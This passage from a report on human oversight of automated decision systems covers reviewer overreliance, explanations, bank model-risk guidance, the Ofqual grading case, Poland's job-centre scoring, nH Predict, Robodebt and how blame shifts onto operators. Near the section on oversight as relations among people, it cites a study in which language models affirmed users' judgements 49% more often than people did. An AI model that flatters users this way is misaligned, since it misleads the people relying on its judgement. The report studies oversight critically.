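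Feedback about rejected claims is skewed because it depends on who appeals. Suppose that reviewers reject all 80 invalid flagged claims and, as in the earlier example, 36 of the 120 valid ones. If one in six of the wrongly rejected claimants appeals and wins, the office will learn of six mistakes among 116 rejections, an error rate of about 5%, when the true rate is 31%. A reviewer who never hears about the other 30 mistakes may become more confident without becoming more accurate. To correct this, the office would have to re-examine some rejections whether or not anyone had appealed, and send the results to the reviewers as well as their managers.

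### Are explanations enough?

Many systems give an explanation with each output, such as the factors that most affected it or a paragraph of reasons. If these explanations allowed reviewers to recognise wrong outputs, they could make up for much of the information reviewers lack.

An early test with professionals gave little support to this hope. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and 12 with a simulated AI recommendation. A third of the recommendations were wrong. Some recommendations had no explanation. Others came with an uninformative statement about diagnostic codes, four relevant features of the patient's history, or experts' rules of thumb for prescribing.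 Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient, giving 1 to the best choices and 0 to the worst.

The clinicians scored 0.357 on average without advice and 0.384 with correct recommendations, a difference that could be due to chance. With wrong recommendations, they scored 0.299. Their lowest score, 0.262, was for wrong recommendations explained by features of the patient's history. This was significantly lower than their score without advice, but Jacobs and colleagues found no significant difference between it and the 0.298 for wrong recommendations with no explanation. The EDPS takes the low score as a sign that simple explanations may encourage overreliance, but the data show only that the explanations failed to protect the clinicians, and leave open whether they made things worse.

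The clinicians also lacked other information that might have helped them. The researchers said that each recommendation came from a different model, so they could not learn how often a particular model was wrong. The top recommendation had a similar predicted chance of success whether it was right or wrong.

More recent experiments have used explanations written in ordinary language. Marusich and colleagues recruited 320 people online to predict either a person's income bracket or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Three-quarters also saw its explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Everyone learnt after each answer whether it was right, but participants who saw explanations were still no more accurate than those who saw only the prediction. Explanations made participants rely more on the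 AI, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a small experiment that also separated the effect of an AI's explanation from that of its answer. Participants got 37.0% of the questions right alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. After they also read its explanation, they got 48.8% right but had become more confident.

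*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports the most favourable of the recent results. It measured appropriate reliance, meaning following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Explanations raised this by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of data. Only the larger gain was statistically significant. The explanations did not help people tell good advice from bad. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

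If explanations only make people follow a system more often, their value depends on how often the system is right. If explanations led the benefits office's reviewers to uphold an additional 4% of all flags, the reviewers would stop about three more invalid claims a week but wrongly reject about five more valid ones. The same increase would improve decisions in an office where most flags were right.

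There is also evidence that explanations help. The EDPS cites a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which suggests that well-designed explanations can reduce automation bias, especially when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have a reason to care about the result. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which explanations of cause and effect helped people recognise when an AI was wrong. People were also more likely to question the AI if its visual and written explanations conflicted.

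These results can be reconciled if an explanation helps mainly when checking it is easier than redoing the task. A reviewer who is told "Income in March was above the limit" can check a payslip that could prove the system wrong, but one who is told "The claimant's profile resembles past invalid claims" has nothing to check. The EDPS reports that many scholars prefer simple models, such as sets of rules, for high-stakes decisions because people can follow every step. The experiments above do not test this directly.

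They also tested only people deciding single cases. A safety officer could use explanations of many outputs to find out that a system relies heavily on postcodes, and a claimant needs an explanation to contest a refusal. An organisation therefore has good reasons to demand explanations, but it should not expect them to replace error rates, original records or feedback.

### Who holds the information?

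| Information | Layers that need it most | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | All three | Provider, with the deployer's own rules for use |
| Error rates, overall and by group | All three | Provider from its tests, deployer from its own cases |
| Inputs used in the case | Real-time | Provider through the display, deployer through its records |
| Evidence from outside the system | Real-time | Deployer and the people affected |
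| Uncertainty | Real-time, with systemic checks | Provider |
| Later outcomes | Real-time and systemic | Deployer, by following up cases |

A provider may want to keep a model's workings secret to stop competitors from copying it or dishonest claimants from learning to evade it. Reviewers can still do their work if they have the inputs, the original records and the share of flags that are wrong. Secrecy is a greater obstacle to a safety officer who discovers that the system wrongly flags self-employed people eight times as often as others. To find out why, she needs either the provider's help or permission to run invented claims through the system, changing one detail at a time.

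Whether the overseer gets this information may depend on the contract. If the contract does not require the provider to hand over logs, announce updates and allow tests, the office has to rely on the provider's goodwill. The office can negotiate most effectively before it signs, and less so once its staff depend on the system. A non-disclosure clause may also prevent the office from comparing error rates with other customers, so that each mistakes a general fault for a local one. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to give deployers some of this information, but an office can ask for all of it when it buys the system.

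### Ofqual and its outside advisers

A public dispute over confidentiality terms arose in England in 2020, after the government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. The exams regulator, Ofqual, developed a statistical algorithm to replace them. Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. The algorithm then adjusted the results using the school's past grades and its pupils' earlier attainment. When the A-level results came out on 13 August, nearly 36% of grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Four days later, after a public outcry, pupils received their teachers' grades instead.

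The EDPS uses the case as an example of oversight without authority. It says that the Royal Statistical Society offered to help but met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement, and that Ofqual's External Advisory Group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. People who took part support some of this account but describe the rest as more complicated.

The Society had offered two experts with no ties to the exam authorities. In a letter to the statistics regulator on 14 August, the Society's president and vice-president, Ashby and Witherspoon, wrote that the proposed agreement would have stopped the experts from commenting on the choice of model for some years. Ofqual (2020) disputed this, saying that the agreement covered only confidential information shared within the group and that members could comment on anything Ofqual had published, including the model details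 it released on results day.

In their answer on 24 August, Ashby and Witherspoon (2020) accepted that signatories could discuss the published model. They objected that how Ofqual had chosen it, including who set the limit on grade inflation and whether that limit was sensible, would stay secret for five years unless Ofqual published it. They added that Ofqual had taken 51 days to reply to their questions about the terms. The two sides therefore largely agreed on what experts could have said about the published model, but still disagreed about the decisions behind it. An adviser who signed could have seen the confidential data and criticised the published method, but on the Society's reading could not have told the public about an unpublished decision that had shaped it.

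The advisory group had more influence than the EDPS account suggests. Ozga, Baird and colleagues, in *Knowledge, Expertise and Policy in the Examinations crisis in England*, report that it advised on the selection of the algorithm, and that most members had the expertise to understand the modelling. Baird was a member, so she knew the process first-hand but also had a stake in how people judged it. The group could help choose among models, but it had no control over the education secretary's direction to Ofqual on 31 March to keep the distribution of grades similar to previous years, as far as possible. Clarke, in *Ofqual advisor*, quotes Baird as calling the priority given to preventing grade inflation "a political direction". One person from the regulator told Ozga and colleagues that the question had become "can we make this work", when they should perhaps have examined the aim more closely.

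More openness might have brought objections sooner. According to Tes' *How Ofqual decided to keep quiet on grading algorithm* (2020), Ofqual's minutes show that it consulted exam boards, but not the public, on the final model. Yet outsiders had identified several of the weaknesses without seeing the data. The Society had warned about uncertain rankings and schools whose results varied from year to year, and respondents to official consultations had raised the problem of strong pupils at schools with poor past results.

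The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, which reviewed the grading models of all four UK nations, found that the regulators had not fully communicated the uncertainty in the results. It also found that people had reviewed few individual results before release, because the regulators expected appeals to deal with any problems. Ofqual held both the teachers' estimates and the algorithm's grades, so it could have listed the pupils for whom the two differed most and had someone review their cases. The review concluded that the concern about such pupils was predictable and that checks of this kind should have been part of quality assurance.

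## Where should overseers sit in an organisation, and what power do they need?

Ofqual's advisers understood the grading models, but they had no control over the aim the education secretary had set. Whether anyone acts on a fault that an overseer finds depends largely on the overseer's place in the organisation, including who pays them, who reads their reports and what they can stop. Bank supervisors have worked out these arrangements in the most detail, because banks have long used statistical models to decide whom to lend to and to estimate how much they could lose.

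### Effective challenge in banks

In 2011, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The guidance made "effective challenge" a guiding principle for banks that use models. Effective challenge means critical analysis of a model by objective, informed people who can get it changed.

According to the two regulators, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. People have stronger incentives to challenge a model if they did not build it, and if their pay and the bank's culture reward criticism. Competence includes technical skill and familiarity with the business that uses the model. Influence comes from explicit authority, rank and the support of senior managers. A bank can demonstrate this influence by pointing to models it changed because of a checker's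 findings. These factors roughly match three of the four conditions for effective oversight: fitting intentions, epistemic access and causal power.

The regulators did not think banks could leave it to a model's users to challenge the model, since users rarely question a result that benefits them. The head of claims at the benefits office might complain if the system let invalid claims through. He has less reason to notice the 36 valid claims that his reviewers wrongly reject each week, because those rejections reduce his spending.

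The Federal Reserve and OCC therefore wanted people with no stake in the result to carry out validation, which means checking that a model performs as intended. Separate reporting lines could help, but supervisors were to judge independence by "actions and outcomes". A model's builders could do some of the testing if an independent person reviewed their work and did further tests. Banks were to review every model at least once a year. If validation revealed serious faults, a bank was to stop using the model or tightly restrict its use until the faults were fixed.

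In April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance with a shorter document, SR 26-2. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), effective challenge requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. The regulators dropped the annual review, and validation timing now depends on the model and how often it changes. They also wrote that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure".

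The law firm Orrick, in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), concludes that the regulators have given less weight to independence. The change is smaller than it looks, because the regulators were already judging independence by results in 2011, and they still warn about conflicts of interest between model developers and validators. But it does make independence harder to check. An examiner can see from an organisation chart that a bank's validators report to the head of lending, but to find out whether their reviews are rigorous anyway, the examiner has to read them and perhaps repeat some of the tests.

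Orrick also points out that the regulators removed their 2011 advice on analysing overrides, which treated a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved results, as a sign that a model needed revision. That advice is worth keeping. Reviewers at the benefits office override 84 of the 200 flags each week, or 42%. Under the 2011 advice, the office would have to ask what was wrong with the system, even though a manager might take the rate as evidence that the reviewers are too lenient.

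SR 26-2 is not binding. Banks will face no supervisory criticism for departing from it, although regulators can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. The 2011 document was also only guidance, but examiners long treated it as if it were law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The regulators expect the new version to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They based both versions on experience and, in 2026, on industry feedback, but not on a comparison of error rates at banks with different reporting lines.

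SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. The regulators described both as new and changing quickly. A bank's version of the benefits office's screening system would still be covered if it was neither generative nor agentic. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that bankers would have to work out the rest for themselves.

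Late in 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework, mainly for the excluded systems (OCC, 2026). It suggests matching controls to the harm a system could do, however simple the technology. A basic agent that can start payments may therefore need tighter control than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Uses with more serious consequences may also need more independent validation.

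### The three lines model

Many large organisations divide responsibility for risk into three "lines". The first line runs the system and is responsible for the results. The second line, risk and compliance staff, sets limits and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board. The Federal Reserve and OCC described a similar division in 2011, in which business units own the models, control staff can restrict their use, and internal auditors assess the whole arrangement without repeating the model validation.

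The lines depend on a person's role in managing risk and whom they answer to, while the three layers of oversight depend on what the person watches.

In a 2023 article, the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett suggested how AI developers could adopt the model. The research and product teams would form the first line, because they make everyday decisions about a system. Risk and compliance specialists would form the second, and internal auditors the third. Schuett argued that this could expose risks that nobody was managing and help the board oversee the company's managers. The article does not report a trial of the proposal. An organisation that deploys the system would also need its own lines, because the developer's auditors do not check how each customer uses it.

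The benefits office could divide the work as follows.

| Line | Who | Power | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Reviewers and the head of claims | Decide claims and run the system | The director |
| Second | A risk officer | Restrict or suspend the system | The director, with direct access to the board |
| Third | An internal auditor | See all records and question anyone | The board |

Suppose a market trader applies for a payment, and the system flags her claim because her income in March was above the limit. A reviewer checks her accounts and finds that a customer paid three months of bills at once. Under the office's rules, this income counts towards the months when she earned it, so he overrides the flag. But the head of claims wants to reject the claim because the system gave it a high score.

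If the head of claims could reverse the decision, the reviewer would have no real power to override. Instead, the office gives the file to a second reviewer, who sees neither the flag nor the first decision. She also finds the claim valid, and the trader gets her money.

The first reviewer records "irregular income" as his reason, and the risk officer receives a copy. One override proves little, so she looks at four weeks of records. Reviewers have overridden 56% of the flags on self-employed people's claims, but only 28% of the flags on other claims. She then runs pairs of invented claims through the system. Both claims in a pair have the same yearly income, but one has equal monthly payments and the other has a few large ones. The system flags far more of the claims with uneven payments, a fault that no reviewer could have established from a single file.

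The risk officer wants to suspend flags on self-employed people's claims until the provider has fixed the system. This would prevent about 24 wrongful rejections a week, because reviewers uphold 30% of the 80 wrong flags in this group. It would also mean paying the 20 invalid claims that the system now finds in the group each week. The head of claims objects because these payments would come out of his budget.

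The director or the board should settle this, because it means weighing one kind of harm against another. But the risk officer needs the power to suspend the flags while they decide. Without that power, 192 people would lose payments they were entitled to during an eight-week delay, and the head of claims would have no reason to hurry. If the risk officer suspended the flags, the office would pay 160 invalid claims over the same period, which would give the head of claims a strong reason to ask for a quick decision.

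Six months later, the internal auditor includes the dispute in a sample of cases. She checks how long the reviewer's reason took to reach the risk officer, whether the suspension held and whether the provider's repair worked, but she does not decide the trader's claim again. She also looks at the risk officer's earlier reports. If the risk officer has sent ten and the office has changed nothing, the second line has no power in practice. An auditor who had helped design the invented claims would have to leave this assessment to someone else. The Federal Reserve and OCC applied the same rule to bank auditors who carry out validation.

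A second and third line can also make people less careful. Reviewers may assume the risk officer will catch any serious problem, while she assumes they would have told her about it. The office can reduce this danger by making one person responsible for acting on each kind of report by a set deadline.

### Six principles of distrust

The legal scholar Johann Laux begins with the possibility that overseers lack the skill to do the job or have reasons to do it badly. He borrows an idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust a democracy partly because its institutions are built on distrust. Elections and courts, for example, protect citizens if an official turns out to be incompetent or corrupt. Laux derives six principles for overseeing AI, mainly in public bodies.

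| Principle | What it could mean in practice | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The organisation gives its reasons for using the system and evidence that the overseers can do their work | Unqualified overseers and oversight that does not work |
| Periodic mandates | Auditors serve for a limited term | Auditors who go easy on a client to win more work |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide together | One person's bias or corruption |
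| Limited competence | Each body has a limited remit, and others check it | An overseer that extends or abuses its powers |
| Legal accountability | People can complain, appeal or sue | Overseers who neglect their duties without consequence |
| Transparency | The organisation discloses how oversight works, how well it performs and whether it uses AI | Human involvement that is only for show |

In the fourth principle, "competence" means legal authority, not skill. The benefits office illustrates the principle, because no reviewer, risk officer or auditor there can both run the system and certify that it works.

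The principles can conflict. An auditor who must leave after three years takes away knowledge that a successor needs time to acquire. Laux expects all six principles to improve overseers' motives, but is less sure about their effect on skill. Groups can also worsen people's errors, for instance if members follow whoever speaks first.

Laux argues that a group of two is almost always too small to make better judgements than its members would alone. Suppose each reviewer at the benefits office wrongly rejects 30% of valid flagged claims and wrongly approves 10% of invalid ones, and that their errors are unrelated. If the office rejects a claim only when two reviewers agree, it will wrongly reject 9% of the valid claims but approve 19% of the invalid ones. With three reviewers and a majority vote, it will wrongly reject about 22% of the valid claims and approve about 3% of the invalid ones.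 Compared with a single reviewer, the majority vote reduces both kinds of error, but the pair approves more invalid claims. An office that cares most about wrongful rejections might still prefer the pair, which also takes less time than three reviewers.

### Proof before reliance

In 2022 Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require of them. The policies therefore give a false sense of security, make faulty algorithms seem legitimate, and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

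Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. If there was no such evidence, the agency would have to run experiments with people using the algorithm. The public could then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

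This would move the burden of proof to the party that can obtain the evidence. A claimant cannot find out how often reviewers at the benefits office wrongly uphold a flag, but the office could test this before launch on old claims it had investigated thoroughly. It might then discover the 36 wrongful rejections a week, most of which would never be found through appeals.

The success of Allegheny County's call workers suggests that Green is too pessimistic about people's abilities in some workplaces. But other reviewers may lack the records and experience those workers had, which is a reason to test each arrangement.

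The proposal has two difficulties. Laux points out that people can agree to count deaths and injuries but may not agree on what makes a decision fair. A test that treats one measure of fairness as settled could create false certainty. An agency can instead publish several measures and let the public or its representatives decide which matters most. The second difficulty is that the old procedure may be worse than the new one, even if nobody has tested it. If the benefits office was wrongly rejecting 60 valid claims a week before it bought the system, blocking the system because of 36 mistakes would leave more people without their money. An agency can address this by testing both procedures on the same cases.

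### Oversight as relations among people

Courts illustrate the limits of relying on individual overseers. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop*, finds that overseeing high-risk decision-support systems is too large a task for judges alone. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) makes a similar argument and proposes dedicated oversight bodies because judges may not fully control the systems they use.

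In *Humans-around-the-loop* (2026), Banks argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships between people. Banks builds on work by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law develops through interaction. If they are right, a reviewer's ability to oversee a system depends on her dealings with colleagues, the system's developers and the people her decisions affect, as well as on the expertise she brings to the job.

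Banks warns that AI can weaken these relationships, because a precise-looking score may make a colleague's opinion seem unnecessary. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred models that did this. The study is more relevant to reviewers who discuss cases with a chatbot than to those who only receive a score.

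The child welfare teams in Douglas County discussed their cases and often discounted the risk score, which fits the idea that discussion helps people question a system. But discussion may also have kept the teams from correcting their own mistakes. Banks offers a theory and does not test whether closer relationships reduce errors.

At the benefits office, the reviewers could spend an hour together each week on difficult claims. This would take four of their 120 hours, or just over a minute per claim. They should write down their own decisions before they talk. The provider's developers could join them once a month. A reviewer could explain how market traders get paid, and a developer could explain why the system treats a large payment as a warning sign.

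### Does distance cost too much knowledge?

Laux's principles keep overseers at a distance from the people they check, whereas Banks wants reviewers and developers to work together. The people who built a system often know it best, so an organisation that insists on distance may get impartial overseers who don't understand the system.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an engineer would recognise 80% of the serious faults in a system she built, but would press for a repair in only 40% of these cases because the work is her own. She would then raise 32% of all serious faults. An outsider might recognise only 40% but press for a repair in 90% of these cases, and so raise 36%, which means that distance alone gains very little in this example. If the outsider could also read the engineer's test results and question her every week, he might recognise 60% of the faults and raise 54%. But if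 managers acted on only half of any overseer's reports, even this outsider would get only 27% of the serious faults repaired.

The Federal Reserve and OCC chose a similar combination in 2011. They said a model's developer was an important source of information for validators, but not an objective one or one to use alone. They also wanted documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works and what its limits are.

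Overseers can find some faults without knowing how a system works inside. Outsiders predicted several weaknesses in Ofqual's algorithm before they saw any data. The risk officer at the benefits office found the problem with uneven income using only the override records and some invented claims, though she would still need the provider's help to find the cause.

An organisation can also let overseers work with developers without giving the developers control over the overseers' pay and promotion. The risk officer can talk to the developers every day as long as neither they nor the head of claims decides her salary, her budget or which reports the board sees. In NASA's terms, she would keep her managerial and financial independence while drawing on the developers' technical knowledge. This arrangement would allow the relationships Banks wants while keeping most of the protection Laux wants.

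Even with a separate risk team, people who work together for years may become reluctant to criticise one another, and a developer can influence an investigation by choosing what to show. Replacing overseers one at a time, rather than all at once, would bring in new people while keeping some experience. Independent overseers are hardest to find at an AI developer with a new kind of system, where almost everyone who understands it may have helped to build it. Such a company might have to move some of its engineers into the risk team and promise them that their former managers will have no say in their careers.

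### What can a small organisation do?

An office with four reviewers may not be able to afford a full-time risk officer and an internal auditor as well. US regulators have mostly responded to this objection by expecting less of small banks. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC accepted that a small bank using a vendor's models might not need its own technical developers, although it still had to choose models that suited its business. According to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*, the OCC later clarified that community banks did not have to validate their models every year.

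Size is a poor guide to how much oversight a benefits office needs. A small bank's failure may do little damage to the financial system, but wrongly losing a payment harms a person just as much when the office is small. The OCC's newer idea of matching controls to the consequences of failure suits benefits offices better. Under that approach, even a small office would have to check a system that can cut off people's income.

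The office could separate the roles without creating new departments. Five offices of the same size could share one risk officer, who would spend a day a week at each. If they used the same system, she would see 1,000 flagged claims a week instead of 200, and could tell a fault in the system from one office's bad habits. The contracts would have to let the offices share their results. Staff from one office could act as the third line for another, as long as two offices did not audit each other and trade favourable reports. Outside auditors could do some of this work, though someone in the office would have to understand their findings and make sure managers acted on them.

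A risk officer who is shared by five offices and visits each once a week will hear about problems later than one who is always there, and a manager may find it easier to ignore her. The offices should therefore agree in advance that she can suspend the system at any of them, and that reviewers can contact her on any day.

An office that can't afford even this could still limit what the system does. For example, it could use the system only to approve straightforward claims faster, and have staff examine all the others without seeing a score. Some invalid claims would get through, but nobody would lose a payment because of a flag the office couldn't check.

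## How do workload, targets and blame shape what reviewers decide?

An organisation can authorise its reviewers to override a system and still arrange their work so that they hardly ever do. According to *Rethinking the Loop* (Center for Democracy & Technology and Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, 2025), people who oversee a public benefits system should, in theory, have the power to intervene in its decisions. Four deployments, in Poland, Britain, the United States and Australia, show how people can lose that power or never get the chance to use it. Some of these systems used simple scoring or matching rules rather than modern AI, but the staff who worked with them faced pressures that reviewers of AI systems also face.

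### When disagreeing takes more work

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using a scoring tool to sort unemployed people into three groups. The tool used 24 answers, eight from existing records and 16 that a counsellor entered during an interview. People in the second group could apply for the widest range of help, while those in the third, about a third of the unemployed, could get almost none. Officially, the result was only advice, and the counsellor could change it.

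*Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) reports that counsellors changed 0.58% of the results. This often-repeated figure comes from the labour ministry and seems to cover only the start of the scheme. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) cites ministry data showing that staff accepted 99.4% of results in the first half-year, which is the same rate after rounding. About half of the counsellors had changed nothing. The researchers think changes probably became more common in later years.

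A low override rate could mean that the tool was usually right, so the researchers' 2019 survey is more revealing. It asked staff at 190 job centres what they did when a result seemed wrong to them. Only 18% always corrected it, 40% mostly did, and 9% did about half the time. The remaining third mostly or always let it stand. The answers are self-reported, but staff had no obvious reason to exaggerate how often they accepted results they doubted.

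Counsellors had little time to disagree with the tool. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. That December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question, and in 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less. A counsellor who disagreed with the tool had to type a justification before moving on to the next person. The ministry could inspect the justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes.

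AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. This fear is evidence of what staff expected their managers to do, but does not establish that managers punished anyone. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) concludes that policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology all affected how staff oversaw the tool, so studying only cognitive biases would miss much of the cause.

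The override rate also leaves out what counsellors did before the tool produced a result. They decided how to explain a question, whether to ask it and which of the fixed answers to tick. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor would tick "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. The 0.58% rate therefore understates counsellors' influence over the results, and neither the unemployed person nor an inspector could see the part it leaves out.

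Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the scheme in 2018, and the government decided to abolish it by December 2019. The court held that parliament should have set out in law which data the tool could use. The ruling did not depend on whether counsellors really reviewed the results.

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool, which recommends which immigration action officials should consider next, has a similar imbalance. The Home Office told the ICO, Britain's information regulator, that the programme behind the tool saves staff from searching for the next case and leaves them more time for casework. Officials can reject a recommendation. But Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, which draws on documents the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests, reports that they must explain a rejection and not an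 acceptance. They also have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection.

Privacy International suspects that officials under pressure from targets and backlogs will simply approve recommendations. The rules make this more likely, but the group's article does not give an acceptance rate, so the British case is weaker evidence than the Polish one. The group took the matter to the regulator in August 2025 in its *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025).

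### A target for agreeing with the forecast

nH Predict is a tool that forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The American insurer UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, the company behind it, in 2020. UnitedHealth's insurance documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. However, the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts.

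One per cent of a 20-day forecast is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, an employee could not add even one day without missing it. If it applied to an average over many patients, she could give one patient two more days only by taking two days from others. Either way, the target would measure her work against the forecast, although her job was to judge whether the forecast suited the patient. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, point out that an overseer under threat loses self-control, one of the four conditions for effective oversight, because somebody else is steering their actions. A target tied to pay or discipline could have a milder effect of the same kind.

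Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The court threw out several of their claims because federal law overrides them, but it let them argue that the company broke its promise about who would make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to make those decisions. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), a Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool. The timing suggests a link, but other changes in the same years could have raised the rate.

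In that March order, the court told UnitedHealth to hand over records on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the care coordinators who make recommendations, as well as the medical directors. The coordinators' records matter because a doctor may be free to decide but still receive a file prepared by a coordinator who has a target to meet. The company must also produce documents about its internal AI review board, but not the tool's source code.

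No court has yet decided whether the tool replaced doctors' judgement. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over UnitedHealth's request to add a new defence, which the patients opposed in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

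Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, describes social media posts that present the tool's "90% error rate" as breaking news. The number comes from the lawsuit's complaint, in which the patients allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. Few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases, so the figure does not measure how often the tool is wrong.

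### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015, tried to find people who had earned more than they declared while receiving benefits. The Royal Commission into the scheme, which reported in July 2023, concentrated on an unlawful method of calculating debts and on the failures of ministers and senior officials. It also said that the way automation removed people from the process was a key factor in the harm. People commonly describe the failure differently, as one of staff processing debt notices without proper review.

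Before Robodebt, an official who noticed a gap between someone's declared income and their tax record could ask the employer for payslips. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so the official needed to know when the person had earned the money. Robodebt instead spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and earned nothing in the second half, the system would treat them as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and so as having received benefits they were not entitled to.

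From 2016 the system sent most of the letters automatically. If the person did not answer or could not find old payslips, it calculated a debt from the averages, usually without an official checking the case. The department had handled about 20,000 cases a year by hand, but at its peak the scheme started about that many each week. A review team sized for the manual caseload could not have kept up, and the promised savings depended on not needing reviewers. In the scheme's first, manual phase, staff had also used averages when people did not supply payslips, so the usual description is partly true. But those staff were following the department's method, which was unlawful however carefully they read each case.

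Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, was among the staff who objected. She told the Commission that she had warned senior managers in 2017 about the errors she was seeing, but the department continued to rely on averages until November 2019. A Federal Court judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Even a reviewer who corrected every file she received could not have helped the people whose files nobody reviewed.

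### How a recommendation moves blame

A reviewer may also follow a system because doing so is safer for her career. The economist Alex Albright studied this among bail judges in Kentucky, who decide whether a defendant must put up money to stay out of jail before trial. In 2011 the state began to recommend release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but not for those with high scores. The scores already existed, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score by comparing similar defendants on either side of the cutoff between moderate and high scores, before and after the change.

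In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright estimates that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 40% in borderline cases. Her explanation is that a recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame with the state if the release goes wrong. The public can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but nobody can see that a person kept in jail would have done no harm. The results fit this explanation but do not prove it, because judges may also have taken the recommendation as the legislature's view of what they should do.

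The same reasoning can be put into numbers for the benefits office. Let q be the probability, in a reviewer's own opinion, that a flagged claim is valid. If she overrides the flag, she will be wrong with probability 1 − q, and if she upholds it, she will be wrong with probability q. Let A be the trouble she can expect from wrongly approving a claim and R the trouble from wrongly rejecting one. Overriding is the safer choice for her only if

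(1 − q) × A < q × R, which means q > A / (A + R)

When both mistakes bring the same trouble, she will override whenever she thinks the claim is more likely valid than not. But in the earlier example, only one in six wrongly rejected claimants appeals and wins. Suppose the office discovers half the wrongly approved claims, and any mistake causes her the same trouble if it is discovered. A is then three times R, and she needs to be 75% sure that a claim is valid before overriding is the safer choice for her. If she can also halve the trouble from a wrongful rejection by pointing to the system's flag, she needs to be 86% sure.

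She might therefore reject a claim she believes is probably valid, even if she does not trust the system. This differs from automation bias, and training her to be more sceptical of the system would not help. The EDPS similarly notes that operators may decline to override a system because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system later turns out to have been right.

When an automated system's failure becomes public, formal authority can shift blame onto the person who holds it, even if that person had little control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone in this position. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the system and its makers at the expense of the nearest operator. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three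 Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel led operators to think that a valve had closed, but the light showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts still put much of the blame on the operators.

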